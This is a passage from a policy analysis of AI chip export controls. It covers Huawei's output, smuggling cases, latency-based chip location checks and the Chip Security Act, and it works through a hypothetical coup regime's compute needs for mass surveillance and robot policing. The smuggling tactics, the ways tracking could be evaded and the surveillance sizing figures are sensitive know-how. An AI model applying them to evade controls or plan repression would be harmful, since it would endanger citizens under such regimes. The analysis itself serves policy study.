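Chinese factories also rely on foreign machines. When the 2022 controls barred American citizens from supporting advanced chip production in China, the toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA withdrew engineers from some factories. Chinese companies now make good substitutes for many etching and deposition machines, but not yet for the best lithography and inspection equipment. Japan supplies most of the light-sensitive chemicals used to make advanced chips.

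ASML still services many of its older machines in China. If it stopped, China's chip output would probably decline gradually, as Russia's airline fleet did. A lithography machine tolerates less deterioration than an airliner in one respect, because a small loss of precision lowers the yield of every wafer it processes. So far the Netherlands and Japan have restricted new machines more tightly than the maintenance of old ones, because China is among their largest customers.

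### Huawei's output and Nvidia's

One for one, Huawei's chips are not hopelessly behind. The table gives makers' peak figures and published estimates.

| Accelerator | 16-bit speed, trillion operations per second | Memory, gigabytes | Memory speed, terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 80 | 3.4 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | About 2,250 | 288 | 8.0 |
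| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 780 | 128 | 3.2 |

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips and has a higher peak speed than Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system of the same period. But SemiAnalysis calculated that Huawei's system draws almost four times as much electricity, or about 2.3 times as much per operation. China has enough power to bear this, but a client state with daily blackouts might not.

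The number of chips matters more than their quality, and estimates of that number differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Neither figure is a count of chips delivered in 2026. Kessler was defending the controls when he gave his estimate, and Bloomberg was reporting a company's plans.

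The combined speed of 200,000 910Cs is about that of 160,000 H100s, or 1 percent of the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide in January 2026. The larger figure would be about 3 percent of that total. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, estimated for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025 that Huawei's output would provide 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. On this forecast, Huawei makes more chips each year but falls further behind because Nvidia is increasing production and improving its chips faster.

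Huawei's stock came from TSMC as well as SMIC. Officials cited by CSIS in 2025 said TSMC had produced more than two million Ascend dies, enough for up to a million 910Cs, for a company that turned out to be a front for Huawei. TSMC stopped after investigators found one of its dies in a Huawei accelerator. Some of China's apparent self-supply in 2024 and 2025 was therefore made in Taiwan and obtained by evading the controls. Since January 2025, American rules have presumed that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted accelerator unless the foundry can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule leaves foundries fewer ways to do so.

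### What Chinese laboratories achieved

Chinese laboratories have produced models close to the best American ones with much less hardware. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours, according to its technical report of December 2024. Meta used about 31 million hours on H100s to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed no better than V3.

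To save computation, DeepSeek's engineers designed V3 to use only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. They also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication, which helped make up for the slow links that Nvidia had built into the H800 to satisfy the 2022 rule.

V3 is weak evidence that the controls had failed, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The better test is whether laboratories can train models on Chinese hardware. Huawei's researchers reported in May 2025 that they had trained a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 of the company's Ascend chips. But the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Ascend chips, met repeated technical failures,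 and gone back to Nvidia chips for training while using Huawei's for inference.

For a regime that only runs downloaded models, the Ascend chips' weakness in training would hardly matter. The controls constrain China's AI laboratories more, because they need chips to train models, test new ideas and serve millions of customers.

### Smuggling on an industrial scale

Chinese buyers have also obtained chips without American approval. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server dealer, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling*, 2026). The indictment alleges that in 2023 and 2024 he and others bought restricted servers, named acceptable customers on false documents, and shipped the servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Two Malaysian shipping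 companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million in ten months, according to Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the charges.

One alleged order was for 27 servers at a total of about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, with up to 8,500 accelerators if each server held eight. That is several times the number Yle's customs data suggest for Russia, and the sales allegedly went through a single dealer.

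In an earlier and much larger case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other men in March 2026 in connection with $2.5 billion worth of servers. Kovar reports that the machines allegedly went from the United States through Taiwan to another company, which repackaged them for China. According to the indictment, as summarised in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the defendants prepared for inspectors by setting out dummy servers with the maker's labels and serial numbers in place of those already shipped. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

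Companies that looked legitimate, transit points in South-East Asia and relabelled goods recur across the cases described in EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

Court cases cover only the smuggling schemes that investigators found. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought a total of between 10,000 and several hundred thousand accelerators into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached forbidden destinations in the three months to July 2025. If a smuggled eight-chip server cost $500,000, $1 billion would have bought about 16,000 accelerators, or 64,000 a year at the same rate.

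The range is very wide, but its middle is comparable to Kessler's upper estimate of 200,000 chips for Huawei's total production. For at least a year, smuggling may therefore have given China nearly as much new computing power as its own factories did. Better enforcement of existing controls could also hurt China more than any new restriction.

Enforcement was slow. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, in June 2025, according to *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (Evertiq, 2026). *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times account of how the Commerce Department's inquiry stalled. By November 2026 the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation. On 23 November, seventeen months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, the Commerce Department put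 the company and six other entities on its trade blacklist, citing a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips (ChinaTechNews, *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

### Locating a chip by the speed of its replies

Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls govern a chip's sale but give officials no way to check where it goes afterwards. Investigators usually reconstruct a diversion from shipping and payment records months or years later. A chip that could prove its location would shorten this delay.

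The most practical method uses the fact that no signal can outrun light:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker stored in it, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the right chip answered, and measures the time the exchange took.
4. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways. Each millisecond therefore allows a distance of at most 100 kilometres.

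Suppose a chip is licensed for use in southern Malaysia and the server is in Singapore. If the chip replies within three milliseconds, it is less than 300 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply over fibre.

A late reply proves much less, because a busy network also causes delays. The server has to tolerate some slow answers from honest customers, and a dishonest one can hide inside that tolerance. Rajaraman and colleagues express the hidden distance as

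*d* = *c* × (*T* − *T*min) / 2

where *c* is the speed of light in fibre, *T* is the slowest reply that the server accepts and *T*min is the fastest that an honest chip achieves. On an ordinary 5G mobile network they found a gap of about 39 milliseconds. That corresponds to 3,900 kilometres, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen, so the test would be useless there.

The proposed remedy is a radio inside the chip's package and a special low-delay mobile service at each approved site. In simulation, this cut the gap to 2.6 milliseconds, and the system rejected every attempt to relay signals from 300 kilometres away. But the simulation covered only one chip on an otherwise empty network, and nobody has built the hardware. Over the wired internet connections that Nvidia's customers already use, the result depends on how steady the connection is and how close the nearest trusted server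 is.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the simpler version, without a radio, would cost under $1 million for new software in the chips and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Engineers have already made a rudimentary version work on the H100. But it gives no information until somebody installs and connects the chip, so it would not immediately detect a shipment diverted on the way to Malaysia.

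Officials could also demand that an owner bring a few randomly chosen chips to an American embassy within a day or two. Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would hardly disturb an honest data centre, since operators swap out failed chips anyway. One American supercomputing centre replaced only about 0.45 percent of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators a year. If smuggled chips failed at the same rate, almost 98 percent would still work after five years, which weakens any hope that they will soon wear out.

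### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

No American law yet requires any of this. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. In early December congressional leaders were adding it to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

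The bill would let the department choose the mechanism and give it up to a year to impose the requirement. Timed replies are one option, but inspections or company statements might also suffice, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that this is too slow and that owners could move chips before an inspection if visits were "periodic" rather than unannounced. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case make the second objection more plausible.

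The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him in private that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation.

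Nvidia has developed software that can estimate a chip's location from communication delays, for use first on its Blackwell chips. Customers choose whether to install it. Rajaraman and colleagues note that it runs under the operator's control, so the operator can switch it off. It will therefore help an honest company keep track of its chips but will not find smugglers, unless the law allows an inspection when a chip stops reporting its location.

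Objections to compulsory tracking apply more strongly to some designs than to others. Timed replies reveal roughly where a data centre is and, because each chip replies separately, how many chips it holds. A foreign bank or ministry may not want a supplier or the American government to know either. But the method does not require anyone to read what the chips are calculating, so it compares well on privacy with renting from a cloud provider.

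Tampering is a harder problem. The owner holds the chip for years, and anyone who extracts its secret key could make another device respond in its place. An attacker might also take over one of the trusted servers. Ansari argues that designers should aim for hardware that shows evidence of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, because no chip will resist a determined state forever. This works only where inspectors can visit, and a regime that has broken with its suppliers will not let them in.

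Buyers would find a chip hardest to trust if it could also stop itself. In the design by Rajaraman and colleagues, each successful location check gives the chip a short permit to keep computing. Without a permit, the chip stops until it passes another check. This would make an accelerator much more like a rented service, which a supplier state could cut off without notice after a coup. Customers are aware of this risk, and Chinese regulators have complained about suspected tracking and remote control in the H20, which Nvidia denied having built in. Any compulsory switch would be a strong argument for buying from Huawei.

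None of these mechanisms could work on chips already in use without the owner's help. Ansari cites an estimate that controls built into the hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. A regime that took power in 2027 would inherit chips without these controls.

### Could China equip a client regime?

A regime that wanted chips only for domestic control would be a small customer. If Huawei made 600,000 accelerators in a year, an order for 3,000 would take half a percent of them. China could equip a few police states without much effect on its own supply, even though it cannot replace Nvidia worldwide.

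There are nonetheless few signs of such exports. Kessler expected most or all of Huawei's 2025 output to stay in China, where technology companies were short of chips. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered older Ascend chips to buyers in the Gulf and Thailand, at most in the low thousands. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Ascend chips, but the ministry withdrew the statement almost immediately. Even state-backed Sberbank reached no deal in its 2026 talks.

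American pressure helps to explain the Malaysian retreat. That same month the Commerce Department had warned that using Ascends anywhere in the world could violate American export controls, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. Malaysia's economy depends heavily on chip factories that sell to the West, so it had much to lose by ignoring the warning. A government already under full sanctions would have much less to lose. Huawei has also been on the American blacklist since 2019, so one more sale could hardly make its position worse.

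The banks, shippers and distributors that would handle the order are more vulnerable, as are Chinese companies that still sell to the West, as SMIC's refusal to make Russia's processors showed. Finished accelerators are easier to supply discreetly than a foundry's services, because a few thousand fit in a few dozen containers and Beijing could use a state company with no Western business. China could also pass on older Nvidia chips as its own companies replaced them.

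On 16 October 2026, China published its own draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported. The draft covers installing restricted models abroad but not accessing them over the internet, and it exempts technology that is already public. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

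The rules could give officials a say when a Chinese company builds a complete computing cluster for a ministry in another country, or supplies it with a model that nobody else can obtain. Their effect, like that of the drone-part controls of the following month, will depend on which applications Beijing approves.

A regime equipped by China alone would depend on one supplier instead of several. Huawei's Ascend chips have their own software, so programs written for Nvidia's chips need adapting to run well on them. The regime would have to adapt its programs again if it later switched away from Chinese chips. Huawei's engineers would probably install the system and be the only people who fully understood it. If Beijing withdrew them, the regime would struggle to expand the system or repair serious faults.

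China would have more leverage over buyers of equipment that wears out or needs constant updates, such as drones, batteries and the internet filters that Geedge sold to Myanmar. It could ask for mining rights, diplomatic support or a higher price, which Russian importers have had to pay. It would also have reason to delay sales until it was clear who would win. Myanmar's junta waited 16 months for its first Chinese internet filters. A new regime that counted on Chinese machines to secure its first year in power might not receive them until that year was over.

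## A worked estimate for a hypothetical new regime

How long a new regime could manage without imported equipment depends on what it inherits, how quickly that equipment fails and what the rulers want to do with it. Suppose a small group seizes power in a state of 50 million people, which has 10,000 H100-class accelerators in government data centres, universities, banks and telecoms companies. The state makes no chips of its own, and supplier states cut it off on the first day.

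Ten thousand accelerators is a small stock by AI industry standards. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI alone used the computing power of 1.74 million H100s, or 174 times as much. Electricity would not be a serious obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, so the whole stock would need about 15 megawatts, or perhaps 19 with cooling.

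None of the figures below describes a real country. They are assumptions, and the last column gives the alternatives tried.

| Assumption | Main case | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators on the first day | 10,000 | 1,000; seizure of up to 100,000 more |
| Share lost each year | 9% | 1%, 3% and 30% |
| Imports | None | 400 to 5,000 a year |
| Growth of the world's compute | 2.5-fold a year | 1.5-fold a year |
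| Speech monitored per person | 20 minutes a day | None |
| Speed of transcription | 1,000 times real time | 200 times real time |
| Compute needed for a given task | Constant | Halves every eight months or every two years |
| Robots | 50,000, with 20% lost each year | 5% and 40% lost each year |

### How often accelerators fail

The 9 percent failure rate comes from Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory another 72. Scaled up to a year, that gives:

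(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 0.09

Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* gives the same yearly rate and multiplies it by three to get 27 percent after three years. The compound figure is slightly lower, at 25 percent, because a chip that has already failed can't fail again.

However, not every interruption is caused by a failed chip. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a study of 19 large training jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures. It also cites a study of a 256-GPU cluster, where restarting the software could resolve 73 percent of failures.

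A South Korean cluster shows how large the difference can be. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) counts 13 GPU hardware failures in 55 days among 504 Nvidia B200 chips, equivalent to 17 percent a year. But for the error codes in most of these cases, Nvidia recommends restarting the program, resetting the GPU or rebooting the server. Lablup describes only one GPU being replaced, which would be 1.3 percent a year. One replacement is too few to give a reliable rate, but 1.3 percent is closer to the 0.45 percent a year that Avellar and Grunewald found at an American supercomputing centre than to 9 percent.

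Newer data from Meta also point to a lower rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on a job with about 32,000 GPUs, or 0.84 per server a year. Faults in GPUs and their high-bandwidth memory caused 30 percent of these interruptions. If each server held eight GPUs, the rate of such faults was about 3 percent per GPU a year. Meta kept the rate low partly by quickly removing malfunctioning GPUs, which is harder for an owner with few spares.

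Some estimates are much higher. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that 30 percent of computing hardware fails each year, because GPUs in the American supercomputer Titan lasted about 2.8 years on average. Titan entered service in 2012, and replacement GPUs installed in 2017 lasted longer. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's hardware failure rate of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If that rate is per server and each failure disables one of eight accelerators, 3 to 7.5 percent of accelerators fail each year.

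SpaceDaily relays the pessimistic view that AI chips last two or three years. But part of the argument for short lives is that new chips quickly make old ones less valuable, which would matter little to a regime that couldn't buy the new ones. The blogger Goedecke collects evidence of longer lives. In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia began making in 2020. Google has said some of its own AI chips were still in full use after eight years.

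The regime might also get failed chips repaired. Around a dozen small Chinese companies repair advanced Nvidia chips, mostly H100s, without Nvidia's support, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). The Decoder's *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100* reports that one of them handles up to 500 chips a month. At a 9 percent annual failure rate, the regime would have about 75 failed chips a month. If half of them could be repaired, the effective loss would be 4.5 percent a year.

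A permanent loss of 1 to 5 percent a year therefore seems most likely for a regime with competent technicians. The main case keeps the 9 percent rate, which leaves some room for poor maintenance, power cuts and ageing.

### Three years of upkeep

Each year the regime loses some accelerators and imports others:

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − failure rate) + imports

At 9 percent and with no imports, about 7,500 of the 10,000 accelerators still work after three years.

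| Lost each year | Left after three years | Left after five years | Eight-chip servers needed each year to hold 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,700 | 9,500 | 13 |
| 3% | 9,100 | 8,600 | 38 |
| 9% | 7,500 | 6,200 | 113 |
| 30% | 3,400 | 1,700 | 375 |

In the main case, the regime needs 900 new accelerators a year, or 113 servers, to keep its stock at 10,000. At the Russian price of about $1 million per server, these would cost $113 million a year, close to the $115 million that Iran earmarked for AI. The government of a country with 50 million people could probably afford that.

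The regime might not find the sellers. Yle's customs data suggest at most about 50 servers a year for Russia. At that rate, or 400 accelerators a year, the regime's stock would slowly fall towards about 4,400 accelerators (400 / 0.09), with 8,600 left after three years and 6,600 after ten.

Smuggling into China has been far larger. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in chips equivalent to between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100s in total over 2024 and 2025. At the low estimate, the regime's 900 a year would be 0.6 percent of the yearly flow. A new regime would not have China's trading companies or its many willing buyers, but it would need to divert far fewer chips.

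The formula treats every accelerator as equally likely to fail, but real ones are not. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. Losses could therefore slow down once the weakest machines were gone, although ageing would speed them up. Servers also fail because of other parts, such as drives, cables and network cards. These are easier to buy than accelerators, and technicians could take them from broken servers.

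### What mass surveillance would need

Reading everyone's phone calls is a demanding test of the remaining stock. Suppose that the regime records 20 minutes of speech per person a day, or about 3,000 words, and turns it into 4,000 tokens of text. A language model with 30 billion active parameters, the ones it uses for each token, then reads all of it and flags anything suspicious. A model performs about two operations per active parameter to read a token, so the daily total is:

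50 million × 4,000 × 2 × 30 billion = 1.2 × 10²² operations

That is 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. An H100 working at 40 percent of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers performs about 4 × 10¹⁴, so the job takes about 350 H100s. Meta achieved 38 to 43 percent when it trained Llama 3, and a model can read large batches of text with similar efficiency. At 10 percent, the regime would need 1,400. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the H100's peak speed, so at 40 percent the regime would need 175.

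Writing is less efficient than reading because the model must produce tokens one at a time. Even so, writing a 100-token daily summary for every citizen would require only about 70 more accelerators at 5 percent utilisation.

Transcription might take more computing power than reading. Twenty minutes of speech a day from each of 50 million people is 16.7 million hours a day. If one accelerator transcribes 1,000 hours of speech an hour, the regime needs about 700 accelerators. With a slower and perhaps more accurate model that transcribes 200 hours an hour, it needs about 3,500. Speech recognition also works worse in languages with little training data, so some regimes would have to accept more errors or use larger models.

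Face recognition adds relatively little. If the whole country had as many cameras per person as Moscow, the earlier estimate of 70 H100s for that city would rise to about 270. All three tasks together would then take about 1,300 accelerators with fast transcription and 4,100 with slow transcription.

In the main case, the stock would take more than 20 years to fall to the required 1,300 accelerators. This is not a forecast of how long the chips would last, but it means the regime could lose most of its accelerators and still monitor the population. The result changes only when several assumptions are unfavorable to the regime at once. With slow transcription and a 30 percent failure rate, the stock would fall below the required 4,100 after two and a half years.

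The size of the original stock makes a bigger difference. A regime that inherited 1,000 accelerators could run the cameras and read every transcript, but its remaining capacity would transcribe only about 55 percent of calls, even with the fast model. After three years without imports, that share would drop to about 20 percent. The regime would probably respond by monitoring known opponents, journalists and officers instead of everyone, which might serve its purpose almost as well.

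These estimates assume the work can wait for a free machine. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,168 Nvidia GPUs at the University of Illinois and projected that large systems would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to cover failures. Adding 20 percent raises the requirement from 1,300 accelerators to about 1,600. A police force that could wait until morning to read last night's calls would need less spare capacity.

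### Falling behind and training a leading model

The regime would do much worse relative to other countries. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it reaches 15.6 times its original size after three years, and the regime's share falls to 0.75 / 15.6, or about 5 percent of its original level. Even if growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the share would fall to 22 percent of its original level.

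To keep its original share, the regime would have to add about 16,000 H100-equivalents in the first year, 40,000 in the second and 99,000 in the third. The total of 155,000 equals about 62,000 of Nvidia's faster GB200s. No smuggling route documented for Russia or Iran has supplied close to that amount of computing power.

Training also takes far more computing than surveillance. *GATE* puts the largest training run at the start of 2025 at about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. All 10,000 accelerators, working at 40 percent of peak speed and doing nothing else, could repeat it in about five months. If leading runs have since grown fourfold a year, a run in early 2027 would need 16 times as many operations and would take the same accelerators more than six years.

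Failures are also more disruptive in training, because one broken chip can stop thousands of others. Salpekar and colleagues found that a job with 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and could take ten minutes to restart, leaving 44 percent of the time for useful work. Their new method raised that to 80 percent. At the same failure rate per GPU, a job with 10,000 GPUs would fail about every three hours, which skilled staff could manage. The regime's main obstacle would be getting enough computing power rather than handling interruptions.

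### More efficient models and AI officials

Better software can more than make up for broken chips. The compute needed to train a model of a given ability has halved about every eight months. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a model costing tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could be reproduced for single-digit millions in 2026. If compute needs kept halving at that pace, the training run of early 2025 would need one-eighth as much compute two years later. The regime could then match the resulting model in about 18 days instead of five months, if it knew the newer methods.

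The compute needed to run models may not fall as quickly. If it also halved every eight months, each accelerator would do about 23 times as much work on a fixed task after three years, and the 7,500 still working would together do 17 times as much as the original stock. If it halved only every two years, they would still do twice as much. Either way, a regime that only wants to maintain its present level of control needs few new chips as long as it can download new models.

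Rulers who want AI to replace their officials need much more computing power. Suppose an AI official reads 5 million tokens a day and writes 200,000. The reading total is high because it rereads its files at every step. With a model of 30 billion active parameters, one H100 could support about 86 of these officials, assuming 40 percent utilisation for reading and 5 percent for writing. Replacing a million clerks would take 11,600 accelerators, slightly more than the regime owns.

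A difficult job might require a model ten times as large, and then doing the work of a million officials would take 116,000 accelerators. To have that many after three years, the regime would need to import at least 108,000, or about 13,500 servers. At Russian prices, they would cost $13.5 billion.

| Task | Accelerators on the first day | After three years, if running costs halve every two years | After three years, if they halve every eight months |
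|---|---|---|---|
| Calls and cameras, fast transcription | 1,300 | 460 | 60 |
| Calls and cameras, slow transcription | 4,100 | 1,400 | 180 |
| A million AI officials, smaller model | 11,600 | 4,100 | 510 |
| A million AI officials, larger model | 116,000 | 41,000 | 5,100 |

If the fastest trend continued, even the larger model would fit on the 7,500 surviving accelerators. Chip controls would then have delayed the replacement of officials by perhaps two or three years instead of preventing it. With slower progress, the regime would still need tens of thousands of imported chips.

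Nobody knows whether either model could do the work of a tax inspector or a judge. Davidson and colleagues derived a far wider range from estimates of the human brain, in which 10,000 H100s would support between about 80 and about 800,000 workers. At the low end, no plausible import programme would supply enough chips.

### Fifty thousand robots

Replacing soldiers and police requires robots as well as computing power. If the regime had 50,000 robots, lost 20 percent of the remaining ones each year and could buy no more, it would have 25,600 after three years. Keeping the number at 50,000 would take 10,000 new robots a year.

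| Lost each year | Robots left after three years | New robots needed each year to hold 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, mostly in storage | 42,900 | 2,500 |
| 20% | 25,600 | 10,000 |
| 40%, in heavy use | 10,800 | 20,000 |

These percentages are guesses, because there is no large fleet of police robots from which to measure a failure rate. The estimate assumes that no lost robot can be repaired, although stripping some for parts would keep others working longer. The fleet would also need about 36,500 new batteries a year, based on the earlier assumptions of two full charges a day and 1,000 charges per battery.

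Even all 50,000 robots would be too few to replace the police. If a charge lasted three hours and each robot used two a day, it would be on duty for 42 hours a week, about as long as a human officer. A state of this size might have 150,000 police, so the robots could do a third of their work at first and about a sixth after three years.

A regime that started with no robots would be weaker still. To reach 50,000 in three years while losing 20 percent annually, it would need to import about 20,500 a year. The rulers would have to keep their human police loyal for those three years, even though the police could see the robots arriving.

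Most of the robots and batteries would come from China, so Western restrictions alone might not produce these losses. The table shows what would happen if Beijing joined the restrictions or threatened a cutoff to extract concessions.

### Three states with better access to chips

The state considered so far has no powerful ally, no foreign data centres and no role in the chip industry. The next table shows the effect of changing one of these conditions at a time. Every state still starts with 10,000 accelerators of its own. The results are each state's computing capacity after three years, measured in H100-equivalents.

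| Type of state | Assumed additions | Stock at 9% failure | Stock at 30% failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated buyer | None | 7,500 | 3,400 |
| Isolated buyer with smuggling | 50 servers a year | 8,600 | 4,300 |
| State with a Chinese patron | 3,000 Ascend 910Cs a year | 14,000 | 8,600 |
| State that seizes foreign-owned data centres | 25,000 usable accelerators at once | 26,400 | 12,000 |
| State inside the chip supply chain | 5,000 accelerators a year | 21,200 | 14,400 |

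#### A Chinese patron

Three thousand Huawei 910Cs have about the same peak speed as 2,370 H100s, so a yearly delivery of that size would more than replace the losses in the main case. The regime's share of the world's compute would still fall, to about 9 percent of its original level after three years.

The assumed delivery is similar in scale to the low thousands of chips that Huawei has reportedly offered foreign buyers. Epoch AI points out that most countries have little reason to buy more, because American chips are faster and better value, but a regime cut off from American chips would have no better alternative.

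A delay would harm the regime less than a refusal. If the first delivery came at the end of the second year, because Beijing waited to see who would win, the stock after three years would be about 12,100 instead of 14,000. A single delivery of 3,000 at the end of the first year would leave 9,500. Any of these stocks would be enough for calls and cameras, but a patron that also supplied robots and batteries would help much more if the regime had begun to replace its police.

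#### Seizing foreign-owned data centres

Foreign companies are building data centres in the Gulf that are among the largest outside the United States and China. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a framework for a five-gigawatt campus in the United Arab Emirates. In return, the country accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, which needs 130 to 180 megawatts, costs $3 billion to $5 billion. New rulers who took over such a cluster would immediately gain ten times the main case's entire stock.

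The owner could respond within hours by closing accounts, locking management software and withholding the keys to stored data. The accelerators would remain in the building, but it is very uncertain how many the regime could use. If it could use none, it would be no better off than the isolated buyer. If it could use all 100,000, about 83,000 would still work after three years at the 9 percent failure rate.

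In the main case, the regime would need only about 3,300 usable accelerators, or 3 percent of the seized stock, to offset three years of losses. Even if only a quarter of the seized accelerators worked and 30 percent of those failed each year, the regime would finish with more accelerators than it had before the seizure.

Keeping a large cluster running takes expertise that the regime could lose when foreign staff left. Lablup studied a cluster a tiny fraction of this size, which five organisations, including Nvidia, ran jointly. Training jobs there took more than eight hours to start. After the teams compared their records and found a storage bottleneck, the start-up time fell below eight minutes. Repairs can also depend on outside servicing. At a cluster of new accelerators described in *SIGMA* (2025), the vendor's servicing schedule was the main limit on how quickly broken servers returned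 to use.

These problems would hurt training most. For surveillance, the regime could run part of the site as hundreds of small systems and keep the rest switched off for spare parts. But after the seizure, no foreign company would install more equipment, and supplier states would have a strong reason to tighten their restrictions.

Owners could reduce the computing power a new regime would gain only by preparing before a coup, for example by installing a proposed type of accelerator that stops working without regular permission from abroad.

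#### A state inside the chip supply chain

A regime could bargain for chips if it controlled factories that the rest of the industry needs. South Korea, with about 52 million people, is close in size to the hypothetical state, and its two memory makers supply 83 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory. If an accelerator needs eight memory stacks, withholding a million stacks would prevent the production of 125,000 accelerators. Supplier states might well prefer to let the regime have 5,000 accelerators a year rather than lose that production.

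Other countries have bargaining power too, because a memory maker needs Dutch and American machines, spare parts and engineers, and earns its money from foreign customers. A complete break would hurt both sides, so each would have reason to settle before stocks ran out. If they didn't, the regime would be in the same position as the isolated buyer, because memory factories alone can't make an accelerator.

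The regime would also need its own engineers to cooperate in making chips, even if its rulers hoped to use those chips to become independent of their citizens. A modern chip factory depends on thousands of specialists, and a strike could stop production without any foreign sanctions.
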